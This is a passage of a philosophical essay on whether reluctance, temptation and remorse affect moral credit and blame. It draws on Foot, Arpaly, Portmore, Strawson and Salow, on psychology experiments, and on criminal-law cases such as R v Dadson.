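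The third finder knows that the owner is a gambler who will probably lose the cash at the races while his daughter goes without a winter coat. We can assume that returning the wallet is still right, because the money belongs to the owner. This finder's reluctance comes from concern for the daughter, so it isn't a defect. But it doesn't fit neatly into Foot's other category, because the circumstances make the act difficult only for someone who cares about the girl. A finder who knew about her and didn't care would return the wallet easily, and he would deserve no credit for finding it easy.

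*Most people do not “value the struggle”* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with lost wallets which suggest that most people make a distinction like Foot's. Bigman and Tamir (2016) asked people about a man on a bus who sees that a woman has dropped her wallet. In one version he hands it to her, and in the other he has to get off the bus and run after her. People judged him more moral when he had to run. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) found that people thought worse of someone who returned a wallet after deliberating than of someone who returned it quickly. Having to run is an obstacle that the circumstances create, while deliberating suggests that the finder was considering keeping the money.

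Arpaly applies the distinction to Kant's two philanthropists, and credits Foot and Hursthouse for much of her discussion. The grieving man cares so much about other people that he helps them even when sorrow tempts him to stay at home. The cold man has to force himself to help even when nothing is troubling him, which suggests that his concern is halfhearted, or that disdain for humanity offsets it. Arpaly warns that Kant says too little about the cold man to be sure of this. People can seem cold, even to themselves, for many reasons. His philanthropy might also be part of a serious effort to become a better person, which would be praiseworthy in itself.

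*The Hidden Values of Resisting Temptation* argues that the effort of resisting temptation can make our activities feel more meaningful. That may be a reason for the greedy finder to value his struggle, but not for anyone else to give him more credit than they would give an honest person.

### Two accounts of moral worth

Foot's distinction helps us decide when difficulty adds credit, but we also need to know what earns credit in the first place. Philosophers generally agree that doing the right thing by accident, as Kant's profit-minded grocer does, has no moral worth.

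Portmore, in *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, describes the two main accounts of what an agent needs, besides acting rightly, for the act to have moral worth. On the "rightness view", which goes back to Kant and has recently been defended by Paulina Sliwa and Zoë Johnson King, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is right. On the "right-making view", the agent must act for the reasons that *make* it right. In Portmore's example, a rescuer saves a drowning child. She earns credit on the first view if she does so because it is her duty, and on the second if she does so because of whatever makes it her duty, such as the fact that the child will otherwise die.

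Many people act for both reasons at once, so it takes an unusual case to separate the accounts. The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't think of one, and decides to turn him in. But when he gets the chance, he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well give up on being good.

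On the rightness view, Huck gets no credit for protecting Jim, since he thinks he is doing wrong. On the right-making view, whether he gets credit depends on what moves him. Bennett reads him as a soft-hearted boy whose sympathy overrides his principles. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no credit if a purely instinctive reaction moved him, like the human fondness for animals with big eyes. But she thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself. They share a language, superstitions and much the same ignorance of the world, and at one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim. If seeing Jim as a person stops Huck from turning him in, Huck is acting for the reason that makes it right to protect Jim, although he doesn't know it is a moral reason.

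Huck does the right thing reluctantly, because his conscience tells him to turn Jim in. His reluctance comes from the racism he has absorbed, so Foot's distinction might seem to imply that it lowers his credit. Arpaly argues that Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to overcome his convictions, which shows how shallow his racism is. She compares him with the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, who complained in his diaries of attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. If Goebbels, tired after a long day, had given in to one of these attacks and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would deserve hardly any credit, even if his reason was the same as Huck's. He usually overcame his compassion easily, and would have given in only because he was tired.

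Both act against their principles, so inner conflict alone doesn't determine how much credit either deserves. Arpaly looks at how deep their good and bad attitudes go. She grants that Huck would be a better person if his moral convictions weren't appalling, but he can still deserve a great deal of credit for what he does.

### Objections to each account

The main objection to the rightness view is that it gives moral credit for the wrong concern. Portmore notes that it would be disturbing to learn that a rescuer cared about doing her duty and not about the child. Michael Smith argues that good people care directly about things like honesty and the well-being of their friends, and that caring only about doing what is right is a kind of fetish.

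Arpaly adds that wanting to do right isn't enough for moral worth. She imagines an extremist named Ron who believes that killing is not generally wrong but that it is wrong for a Jew to kill a Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but his principle gives the correct answer only by accident. A defender of the rightness view can exclude Ron by requiring that the agent *know* what is right, but that requirement also excludes Huck. The defender would then have to say that Huck's refusal reflects well on his character but doesn't earn him credit as a right act.

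The main objection to the right-making view is that someone can respond to a good reason and still be right by accident. Portmore imagines a Huck who cares so much about Jim's freedom that he would help Jim even if he knew that Jim planned to kill several white children in revenge. This Huck is lucky that Jim has no such plan. Portmore concludes that we can't tell whether Huck deserves credit until we know whether he also cares enough about the other people Jim's freedom might affect.

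This seems too strict. A father who would lie in court to protect his guilty son cares too little about justice, but he still deserves some credit for sitting up all night with the boy when he is ill. His fault would matter only in a situation that hasn't arisen.

Portmore also has an example that he thinks refutes both accounts. A patient will die unless two surgeons, Slice and Patch, operate that afternoon. Slice has to make the cuts and Patch has to do the stitching. If only one does her part, the patient will die in agony, but if neither does, he will die without pain. Both surgeons want him dead, and each has decided to take her husband golfing whatever the other does. Since each knows that the other won't operate, the right thing for each to do is to go golfing. Portmore stipulates in one version that they go because it is right, and in another that they go because of whatever makes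 it right. They don't seem to deserve any credit in either version.

Portmore concludes that credit requires the agent to value what ultimately matters, such as the patient, in the right way and to the right degree. A defender of either older account could reply that the surgeons don't really act for the reasons he stipulates, since they would have gone golfing without them. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and it is unclear how many rival views there are. Portmore admits that Arpaly and Julia Markovits, whom other philosophers count as defenders of the right-making view, may already agree with him.

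### Reluctance that comes from a competing duty

The reluctant official can get full credit on either of the two main accounts. If she opens the gate because it is right, her dread comes from recognising that she also has a duty not to ruin people's farms. Someone who cares about doing right would naturally be troubled by that duty. If she opens it because people in the town would otherwise drown, the concern for others that makes her want to save them also makes her sorry for the farmer. In either case, her reluctance does not show that her motive for saving the town is weak.

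On Arpaly's account, the deeper the moral concern behind a right act, the more credit the person deserves for it. The official's reluctance need not make her as halfhearted as the cold philanthropist, since Arpaly distinguishes attitudes that conflict because of their content from those that conflict only because of the circumstances. Disdain for humanity conflicts with benevolence by its nature, while a love of sport conflicts with a love of philosophy only if, say, a basketball game clashes with a talk. The official's concern for the farmer conflicts with her concern for the town only because of where the river runs, and she would have acted on both if the water could have gone elsewhere.

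Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, similarly argues that temptation sometimes accurately represents morally important features of the situation. The official may be tempted to leave the gate shut, and the farm is a real but insufficient reason to do so. *Temptation in Mengzi 1A7* (2024) finds a related idea in the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. In the passage it discusses, a king can't bear to see a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and replaces it with a sheep. Mengzi remarks that a noble person who has seen animals alive can't bear to see them die, and so stays away from the kitchen. The essay argues that such a person's compassion exposes him to temptation, and that this is a drawback of being virtuous. Many modern followers of Aristotle, by contrast, hold that a person who is highly vulnerable to temptation isn't virtuous at all.

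If reluctance can come from a proper concern for others, its absence may count against someone. A decent surgeon in Slice's position would also stay away from the hospital if she knew that Patch wouldn't come, but she would hardly enjoy her golf. Similarly, if the glad official feels nothing for the farmer, he may not care about him. On Portmore's view, this lack of concern could reduce the official's credit even for saving the town. If he would have flooded the farm just as readily to protect an empty warehouse, it was partly luck that he flooded it for a good enough reason.

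But the lack of a painful feeling can be a misleading sign of indifference. Arpaly points out that when she is thirsty, she feels her desire for a soda more intensely than her concern for her friends, though she cares about her friends more. She treats emotion as one of three rough guides to what people care about, along with what they notice and how much it takes to stop them from acting. If the glad official noticed the farmhouse on the map, telephoned twice and would have waited all night for a chance to spare the farm, he cares about the farmer and may deserve as much credit as his reluctant colleague.

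### How children and adults judge inner conflict

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom's *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016) examines how people judge inner conflict. In the first experiment, 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults heard about two child characters who kept a promise to tidy up. One found it easy, while the other found it hard because she also wanted to break the promise. When asked who should get a prize for doing something good, 78% of the children chose the character who felt no conflict, while 69% of the adults chose the one who did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*.

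Three more studies added stories about helping a sibling and telling the truth to a parent, and included children up to age eight. Children still tended to think that the character who felt no conflict was "more good", and adults still tended to prefer the one who had overcome temptation. In all, more than 250 children and nearly 400 adults took part.

When both characters did the wrong thing, three- to five-year-olds again preferred the one who felt no conflict, but older children this time agreed with the adults that the one who struggled was morally better. Adults may not extend this leniency to the act itself. Schwartz and Inbar, in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, found that observers judged people who thought their own behaviour was wrong to have better characters, but rated the behaviour as *more* wrong.

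Starmans suggests that children may have little experience of wanting to be good and bad at the same time, and that people learn to value willpower as they grow up. But she doubts that adults would admire every struggle. For example, someone who overcomes a temptation to molest a child is unlikely to seem better to them than someone who never felt it.

McManus and colleagues found that adults usually judge a person who was never tempted to be morally better than one who overcame temptation. They asked people to invent situations in which overcoming an immoral temptation would be more virtuous than not feeling it, then used ten of these in a study of 350 adults. Even in these cases, 72% of participants favoured the untempted person when they had to choose who was "more good", and 75% did so when they rated the two on a scale. No story produced a majority for the person who had struggled.

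Foot's distinction may explain part of the disagreement. In Starmans and Bloom's stories, a child who would rather play outside than tidy up has an innocent desire. The child who isn't tempted doesn't like playing outside, so she gives up nothing. In one of McManus and colleagues' examples, the tempted person wants to steal the cash from a lost wallet, and that desire is a moral fault.

*Temptation and Virtue* (2025) tested several explanations and gives this one some support. It made no difference whether the characters were children or adults. In a study of 328 people, 63% praised the tempted person more when the other person disliked the tempting activity, compared with 53% when the story didn't mention a dislike. In another study, 310 people praised the untempted person more when giving in would have harmed others. When giving in would only have interfered with the person's own goals,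 praise didn't differ significantly overall, and the results depended partly on the order of the stories.

People may also be giving credit for sacrifice more than for inner conflict. Zhao and Kushnir (2022), in *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, retold some of Starmans and Bloom's stories without saying that the tempted child also wanted to do the right thing. Eight- and nine-year-olds now judged much as adults did, with 71% of their choices favouring the child who gave something up, against 75% of adults' choices. Yet adults thought that this child wanted to do the right thing less than the other child did, so they seemed to be giving her credit for what she gave up.

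Most of these stories are about people who want something for themselves, so we can learn little from them about someone who is reluctant because she owes something to another person. The footbridge experiments by Everett and colleagues are closer to that case. Participants rated people who endorsed the push more favorably when those people found the decision difficult.

Even in stories about temptation, moral judgments of characters usually depend far more on what they do than on whether they struggle. In the first study in *Temptation and Virtue*, 141 people rated how moral various characters were on a seven-point scale. Conflicted characters scored about 2.9 points higher if they did the right thing than if they did the wrong thing. Among characters who did the right thing, those who felt no conflict scored only about 0.1 points higher than conflicted ones, a difference that was not statistically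 significant.

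## Blame for the remorseful and the remorseless wrongdoer

Neither embezzler deserves moral credit, since neither did anything right. Both stole from a pension fund to buy a bigger house, and they differ only in what they felt afterwards. To see what difference an attitude *during* the theft might make, we can add a third, reluctant embezzler. She steals the same sum for the same purpose, but she first spends an hour at her screen thinking about the pensioners, and she feels sick as she makes the transfer.

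A reluctant embezzler may stop thinking about the theft within days, while someone who stole cheerfully may be horrified a year later. People tend to confuse reluctance with remorse because they expect someone who hates what she is doing to be sorry afterwards.

### Why remorse comes too late to justify the theft

The remorseful embezzler's theft was unjustified because the money belonged to other people and she had no good enough reason to take it. Her remorse changes neither fact. If remorse could justify the theft, nobody could have known at the time whether she was allowed to take the money, because that would depend on how she felt years later. And if the theft were justified, she would have nothing to feel remorse about, which is the same problem that arises with the guilt of Walzer's politician.

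McQueen (2017) argues in *When Should we Regret?* that we should not regret a decision if the reasons available to us when we made it were good enough. In one example, Kim, a 48-year-old investment banker, now wishes she had spent her life as an environmental activist. She wanted to study economics when she was 18, and at 25 she found finance worthwhile. McQueen thinks Kim has good reason to change jobs but none to reproach herself, because she did not hold her present values when she chose her career.

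McQueen calls a decision "justified" if it makes sense given the person's own values and projects. This standard is weaker than moral justification, and an embezzler who cared only about money might meet it. But later feelings don't change the moral justification of an earlier act either. The embezzler's later remorse doesn't make her theft any better, just as Kim's later dissatisfaction doesn't make her early choices bad.

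### When the wrongdoer ends up glad

Later gladness is a harder case than later remorse, because it sometimes seems to vindicate a bad decision. Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, though he allowed that the family might still have a legitimate complaint.

Salow's *Partiality and Retrospective Justification* adds a case about parents. A childless couple can adopt either Alfred or Bob. Without them, Alfred will have a difficult but reasonably satisfying life, while Bob will almost inevitably be miserable. They know this, but choose Alfred because he has a cute smile. They should have chosen Bob. Years later they love Alfred as their son and are extremely glad that they chose him.

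Salow accepts the view, which he credits to Elizabeth Harman and R. Jay Wallace, that later approval does not affect whether an act was right or wrong. The couple still acted wrongly. But Salow claims that they should not feel remorse and, more tentatively, that others should not blame them.

Salow does not extend this protection to everyone who is pleased with how things turned out. Suppose Gauguin had bet his family's savings on a single number at roulette and won. He would be glad he did it, but he should still feel terrible about the risk. Salow therefore judges a decision by the agent's later values and the information available when the agent decided. By this test, the roulette bet looks reckless. The adoption looks good, because the couple knew all along that it would help Alfred, and Alfred's welfare now has a special claim on them. Salow counts only values that have a genuine claim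 on a person, since perverse enough priorities could make any act look right.

Salow imagines that an acquaintance, Omar, can sail to one island and save your daughter or to another and save three children. Omar has no special tie to any of them, so he ought to save the three, but he can picture your daughter's face and saves her. He does wrong and has no excuse. The other parents can blame him, but it would be very strange for you to, because in his place you would rightly have saved her too. Salow thinks the couple are now in the same position toward their younger selves as you are toward Omar. He adds that when we blame wrongdoers we call on them to feel remorse, so if remorse would be out of place, other people's blame is too.

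Salow admits that one could reject the comparison between other people and one's past self. You had no part in Omar's choice, whereas the couple made theirs and have to answer for it, above all to Bob. Salow considers the view that only Bob may blame them, but he is inclined to say that Bob can be upset, and perhaps demand compensation, without being justified in blaming them. This is hard to accept. Bob's complaint is that they left him to a miserable life because of another boy's smile, and their love for Alfred does not answer it.

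The couple can be glad about Alfred without giving up their remorse. In *Making Peace with Moral Imperfection*, Golub (2019) separates preferring the life one has had from approving of everything that led to it. In one of his examples, Tyler lied about his credentials on a job application. He thinks lying was wrong and wouldn't do it again, but he doesn't wish he had never done it. Golub thinks this is rational because Tyler has become attached to particular people and projects that the lie brought into his life, and because it helped make him who he is. Tyler can't yet be attached to whatever a future lie might bring. On this view, he can prefer his actual life and still feel guilty.

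The same reasoning applies to a teenager who conceives a child on a whim, an example from Philosophy Talk's *The Logic of Regret* (2015). Once she has the child, she can't regret the decision, even if it was irrational. Her love gives her a reason to be glad now, but she didn't have that reason when she decided. In *On Vindication in Ethical Life*, Owen (2023) treats vindication and justification as different ways of accounting for what one has done and argues that any ethical outlook needs both. If so, Gauguin's paintings might vindicate him without justifying his leaving.

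Suppose the remorseless embezzler's new house is next door to a man she later marries, and they have a daughter. She can be glad her life went this way, but even Salow's argument doesn't protect her from blame. She had no idea when she stole the money that it would lead to a daughter, so the theft looks no better given what she knew then.

### Aristotle on regret and the involuntary

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems to let a later feeling change the nature of an earlier act. He writes that what people do because of ignorance is never voluntary, but is *involuntary* only if it causes them pain and regret. Someone who acts because of ignorance and isn't sorry has acted neither voluntarily nor involuntarily.

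Suppose two nurses each give a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle, and both patients die. One nurse is distraught when she finds out, while the other, who disliked her patient, is pleased. Aristotle would say that only the distraught nurse acted involuntarily. This is puzzling, because the nurses did the same thing with the same knowledge, and their feelings differed only afterwards.

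The remark makes more sense if "involuntary" means *against* the agent's will, not just without it. The distraught nurse's reaction shows that she would never have given the drug had she known what it was, so the death went against something she already wanted. The pleased nurse's reaction suggests that the death did not go against anything she wanted. On this reading, regret is evidence of an attitude the nurse had all along.

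If regret itself made the difference, the status of an act could change at any time. The pleased nurse might undergo a religious conversion ten years later and come to regret the patient's death, but it would be odd to say that her act had then become involuntary. And if the other nurse had died before learning of her mistake, the patient's death would still have been against her will.

Aristotle's remark therefore supports a limited inference from people's reactions to their attitude towards the victim. It doesn't show that either nurse was more justified than the other, since both had every reason to trust the label. It also doesn't excuse the remorseful embezzler, who knew whose money she was taking. Nor does it excuse the reluctant one, since Aristotle says that a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily, although nobody would want to do that for its own sake.

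### Blame and the quality of a person's will

The nurses' reactions matter to us because we care about other people's attitudes as well as what they do. The philosopher P. F. Strawson based his account of blame on this concern. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he points out that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but I will resent the contemptuous person in a way that I won't resent the helpful one. When we resent someone, we are responding to what Strawson calls the quality of that person's will. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a commentary on the lecture, recalls Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked. The dog may only be working out whether to fight or flee, whereas people care about how others regard them.

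Strawson describes two ways to deflect resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" or "He had to do it" suggest that the injury didn't come from ill will or indifference. Pleas such as "He's only a child" suggest that the person isn't someone we should resent at all, at least for now. Strawson's discussion of "He had to do it" mentions an agent who reluctantly causes an injury "for reasons which acceptably override his reluctance". The floodgate official who dreads ruining the farm can make this plea, but the reluctant embezzler can't, because a bigger house is not an acceptable reason to override her reluctance. Her hour at the screen doesn't excuse her, but it might still reduce how much blame she deserves.

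### Whether reluctance lowers blame

The reluctant embezzler may deserve less blame than a cheerful one, because her distress shows some regard for the pensioners. But it also shows that she knew stealing from them was wrong and did it anyway, so she may deserve more.

Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, support the lenient view. They use the term "moral counterworth", the negative counterpart of moral worth, for the discredit someone deserves for a particular wrong act. A wrong act that results from coercion or innocent ignorance has none. But a driver who knowingly drives with faulty brakes and hits a pedestrian deserves discredit, even though he didn't mean to hit anyone.

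Tal and Tierney compare three people who reveal a friend's embarrassing secret at a party, knowing that it is wrong. Cecile and Sebastian don't want to do wrong, but Cecile gives in to the temptation to be the centre of attention, and Sebastian gives in to a desire to humiliate his friend. Isabelle wants attention, like Cecile, but also wants to do something wrong. Tal and Tierney judge Sebastian and Isabelle much more blameworthy than Cecile. They conclude that discredit depends both on the concrete reasons that move people and on their attitude to right and wrong as such.

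A critic could reply that the three acts are equally discreditable and that Sebastian and Isabelle merely have worse characters. Tal and Tierney answer that the stories say too little about anyone's character to support this. Even if all three had the same character and record until that evening, Isabelle still seems more to blame. They concede that the critic can always say the motive itself reveals a worse trait, which is very hard to rule out. So they also appeal to Arpaly's principle that people deserve more blame for acting from ill will than for merely lacking good will. Since the wrongness of an act is never a good reason to do it, doing something *because* it is wrong shows ill will.

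However, a cheerful embezzler wants a house and has no particular wish to do wrong, so she is not like Isabelle. A closer comparison is between Cecile and a fourth gossip who knows that telling the secret is wrong and doesn't care. Cecile has a good desire that the fourth gossip lacks, but she overrode it, and it is less obvious that an overridden desire should affect how much discredit her act deserves.

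Reluctance can affect blame by changing what the agent would have been willing to do the act for. Suppose the cheerful embezzler would have emptied the fund to buy a new sofa, while the reluctant one would have left it alone for anything less than the house. They steal the same sum, but the reluctant one gives the pensioners more weight. On Strawson's account, this difference in regard for the victims should make some difference to blame, though it need not be large, since she still put an extra bedroom ahead of their retirement.

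Those who blame the reluctant embezzler more because she knew better are right that knowledge makes a wrong worse. A clerk who carelessly mistakes the pensioners' money for his bonus is less to blame than someone who takes it knowingly. But a cheerful embezzler also knows whose money it is, so knowledge alone can't make the reluctant one more to blame than the cheerful one. A defender might say that the reluctant one's revulsion gave her an extra warning, which she ignored. But the cheerful one lacked this warning only because she cared less, and it would be strange if caring less about one's victims reduced one's blame. The exception is someone who *can't* care, for example because of a severe mental illness. Strawson's other kind of plea then applies, and the reluctant embezzler is more to blame because she was able to care and the other person wasn't.

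So the effect of reluctance on blame depends on the kind of reluctance. Distress on the pensioners' behalf lowers blame, especially if it shapes what the embezzler does, as when she leaves the smallest pensions alone. Fear of prison does not, because it shows no regard for anyone but herself. If she claims that she thought the money was a loan, but a colleague saw her crying over the transfer, her reluctance counts against her because it undermines her excuse. And if she has felt sick every month for ten years and made the transfer each time, she has had 120 chances to act on her concern for the pensioners, and it has never been enough to stop her.

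Ordinary judgements may reflect both views, as they seemed to in Schwartz and Inbar's study of littering.

### A man forced to kill his friend

In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) tested how a wrongdoer's attitude affects judgements of his responsibility when he has little or no choice. Their participants read about Bill, who discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers give Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank. In one version, Bill wants to kill Frank and shoots him "feeling no reluctance". In the other, Bill is horrified and shoots him "reluctantly".

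The researchers also varied how much choice Bill had. In the moderate version, there are three nervous hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and Bill thinks he might be able to resist. In the severe version, eight hijackers will kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if Bill refuses. The first experiment used these two versions with 72 philosophy students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The second, with 48 students, added a version in which a drug makes Bill unable to disobey. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death.

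| Bill's attitude | Some chance to resist | No realistic chance to resist | Drugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Does not want to kill Frank | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

The first two columns average the results of both experiments. Participants held Bill more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, and the effect was statistically significant in each experiment. In a third experiment, students read a version in which Bill, under no constraint, follows Frank through the streets and shoots him, and they gave a mean rating of 6.44. Bill got a lower rating when he wanted to kill Frank but had eight hijackers around him, so his circumstances also mattered.

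Woolfolk and colleagues also combined four ratings into a scale of blameworthiness: whether Bill was to blame, whether he should feel guilty, whether his act was wrong, and whether he acted properly. The eager Bill again scored significantly higher. Because the scale mixes ratings of the act with ratings of the man, we can't tell from this result whether participants thought the *shooting* was more wrong, or less justified, when Bill did it willingly.

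The two Bills differ in motive as well as reluctance. Before the hijacking, the eager Bill has decided to murder Frank, while the reluctant Bill has decided to forgive him. When the eager Bill shoots, he is taking an opportunity to kill his wife's lover "and get away with it". A cleaner test would compare two men who both shoot only to save the other passengers, one with horror and one without. The second experiment was also small, with an average of eight students for each version of the story.

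### Quick and hesitant decisions to do wrong

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, varied how long a decision took. In their first experiment, 119 people read about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly what to do, while Nate decides only after long and careful deliberation. Participants who read that both men kept the money judged Justin's moral character to be worse. They also thought he had felt more certain, and this perceived certainty statistically accounted for the difference in their character judgments.

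In the second experiment, 553 students read a more disturbing story. Pamela, who is struggling to support her two children, works for a wealthy man who is suspiciously obsessed with her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Pamela takes either three seconds or three days to decide. When she accepted after three seconds rather than three days, participants judged her character more harshly and thought that money had mattered more to her, relative to protecting her children.

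These results conflict with earlier work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. They asked people about a hospital director choosing between paying for a sick child's transplant and buying equipment. People judged him more harshly the longer he deliberated, whichever option he chose. Tetlock and colleagues argued that this was because it is wrong even to contemplate putting a price on a child's life. Critcher and colleagues repeated the part of the study in which the director lets the child die, with 181 students and the original wording, and found the opposite. On a nine-point scale of how far he deserved dismissal, punishment and the loss of a friend, the quick director scored 4.15 and the slow one 3.39.

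The experiments support the idea that people go easier on wrongdoers who seem torn. But hesitation is only a rough sign of reluctance for the victim's sake. Nate, for example, might have spent the time looking for security cameras. Critcher and colleagues also cite research in which people judged crimes more harshly when they involved more planning, and careful planning also takes time. Their own two experiments asked about the decision-maker's character, so they don't show whether participants thought keeping the wallet was any less wrong when Nate did it.

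### What remorse changes

Remorse can be evidence of what a wrongdoer felt at the time, as it is for Aristotle's regretful agent, but it is much weaker evidence in the embezzler's case. She may have cared about the pensioners all along and avoided thinking about them, in which case her attitude when she stole was slightly better than indifference. She may have cared nothing for them until she met one, in which case she has changed and the theft was as callous as it looked. Or she may be sorry only that the auditors found out.

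But remorse can matter to blame even if it reveals nothing about the theft. Strawson holds that asking for forgiveness involves both admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and repudiating that attitude. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. The remorseful embezzler can sincerely ask the pensioners for forgiveness. The remorseless one can't, since she still holds the attitude they resent. They may decide, for their own sake, to stop being angry with her, but she has given them no repudiation to accept.

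We therefore need to distinguish how much blame someone deserves for an act from whether people should go on blaming her. Salow points out that once a wrongdoer has made amends and been appropriately forgiven, it is inappropriate for anyone, including the victim, to continue blaming her, though her act was as wrong and inexcusable as before. If blaming someone involves calling on her to feel remorse, as he suggests, there is also less to call for when she already feels it. Scanlon sees blame as a change in one's relations with a person. On that view, her remorse may give others a reason to reverse some of the change.

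Trust is a separate question because it concerns what she will do next. Someone who is horrified at having robbed pensioners is probably less likely to do it again than someone who isn't, which is one reason courts consider remorse in sentencing. But the pensioners can forgive her and still not want her to run the fund, since her remorse may be sincere and she may still give in to temptation when she sees another house she likes.

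### Whether remorse only adds misery

Some philosophers think that the remorseless embezzler is right not to torment herself, though she was wrong to steal. In his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza argued that repentance is not a virtue because it does not arise from reason, and that someone who repents of an act is doubly wretched. Akadem's *Le Repentir*, a short French guide to the passage, explains that for Spinoza all our acts have necessary causes, and only imagination makes us think the past could have gone differently. But Spinoza added that since people rarely live by reason, repentance does more good than harm.

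The German philosopher Rüdiger Bittner defended a similar view in 1992 without relying on the claim that everything is necessary. As McQueen reports his argument, acting badly is already a misfortune, and regret adds a second one. A reasonable person would admit that she did wrong, pay full attention to the harm and move on without the pain of regret. She might understand her past better, since regret can distort people's view of it. Bittner's ideal embezzler would therefore confess, repay the money and never steal again, but she would not suffer over it.

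McQueen replies that the pain is useful because people who expect it are more careful and people who remember it are less likely to repeat a mistake. This is plausible, but it makes remorse valuable only as a deterrent, and Bittner could say that someone who reasoned well enough wouldn't need one. McQueen's more fundamental reply is that feeling some pain seems to be part of fully appreciating a wrong. If someone apologises for a wrong and then tells us that she doesn't regret it, we may doubt that she has grasped what she did. McQueen agrees with Bittner that regret is pointless when the decision was justified, but not that it is pointless when we were at fault.

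Bittner imagines a person saying of a past deed, "I am no longer in it." *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* objects that anyone who had suffered a great injury would find this hard to hear from the person who inflicted it. If the wrongdoer really has changed, the paper argues, we would expect her to feel *more* regret about what she used to be willing to do. Bittner's view also makes it harder to see her as the same person who did the deed, since she no longer finds herself in it.

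Bittner could answer that his embezzler accepts that she is the one who must repay the money, and withholds only the pain. But as Strawson stressed, people care a great deal about how others regard them, and the pensioners may want her to mind what she did to them as well as admit it. It is hard to imagine someone who minds having robbed a widow of her pension but feels nothing unpleasant at the thought. That gives the embezzler a reason to feel some remorse, though not for ever. Once she has apologised and repaid what she took, another ten years of misery would not help the widow.

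## How criminal law treats justification, duress and remorse

If the remorseful embezzler is tried, her remorse will not help her until sentencing. A criminal court asks first whether she did what the law defines as an offence, then whether she has a defence, and only after a conviction how severely to punish her. Defences include justifications and excuses, roughly in Austin's senses, though English courts rarely need to distinguish them. Smith (1989), in *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*, explains that someone who killed excusably, for instance by accident, was not a criminal but once had to forfeit his goods, while someone who killed justifiably kept them. Since the abolition of forfeiture in 1828, either kind of defence has led to the same verdict of not guilty.

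### The constable who didn't know

In 1850 a constable named George Dadson was guarding a copse in Kent from which people had been stealing wood. A man came out carrying some, ignored Dadson's calls to stop, and ran. Dadson had no other way of stopping him, so he shot him in the leg.

Dadson, a constable, shot and wounded an escaping wood thief. The court assumed that a constable could lawfully wound an escaping felon to arrest him. Stealing wood was a felony only if the thief already had two convictions for it. This thief had several, but Dadson didn't know that. The judge told the jury that a felony unknown to Dadson could not justify the shot. The jury convicted him of shooting with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, and the judges who reviewed the case agreed. According to a history of police firearms in Top Cover, Dadson got five days in prison.

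The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued for many years that *R v Dadson* was wrongly decided. If the decision were right, he thought, a British soldier who shot an enemy in battle, believing he was shooting his own drill sergeant, would be a murderer. Smith replies that murder means killing someone under the Queen's peace, and an enemy soldier isn't, so part of the offence is missing. In Dadson's case every part of the offence was present, so the only question was whether he had a defence.

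Gardner makes the same distinction in *Justifications and Reasons* by comparing Dadson with Deller, the defendant in a 1952 case. Deller told a buyer that his car was free of debt. He thought he was lying, but what he said was probably true, so he had made no false statement and the court quashed his conviction. A person needs a justification only if he has done the prohibited thing, and only then does it matter why he acted.

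### Deeds and reasons

Paul Robinson defends a "deeds" theory of justification, on which an act is justified if it in fact prevents a greater harm or achieves a greater good, whatever the agent knew. On this theory, Dadson's shot was justified because it stopped a felon. George Fletcher and Gardner defend a "reasons" theory, which requires both that there was a good enough reason for the act and that the agent acted for that reason. Dadson fails the second condition. Robinson and Fletcher began this debate in 1975. In *Unwitting Justification*, Westen (2018) admits that theorists have continued it even though Dadson's may be the only real case anyone can document.

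Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, argues that the deeds theory communicates the law's rules better. People want to know what they may do, and they can learn this from a rule like "you may shoot an escaping felon". Whether a constable knew he was shooting a felon seems to be a further question, about his guilt. Robinson (2011), in *Objective Versus Subjective Justification*, adds that the theory gives better results for people who help or resist someone who is justified without knowing it. Suppose a bystander knows that the fleeing man is a felon and trips him so that Dadson can take aim. It would be odd if the bystander were helping to commit a crime just because Dadson didn't know the man was a felon. Robinson and Darley (1998), in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, report that ordinary people's intuitions fit the deeds theory and conflict with the reasons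 theory.

Malicious people can still be convicted under the deeds theory. Westen discusses Jill, who shoots Earl dead because she dislikes his nose. She doesn't know that Earl is about to murder a business rival and that killing him is the only way to prevent it. Jill did everything she believed necessary to commit murder, so on either theory she is guilty of at least attempted murder. The two sides disagree about whether she is also guilty of murder.

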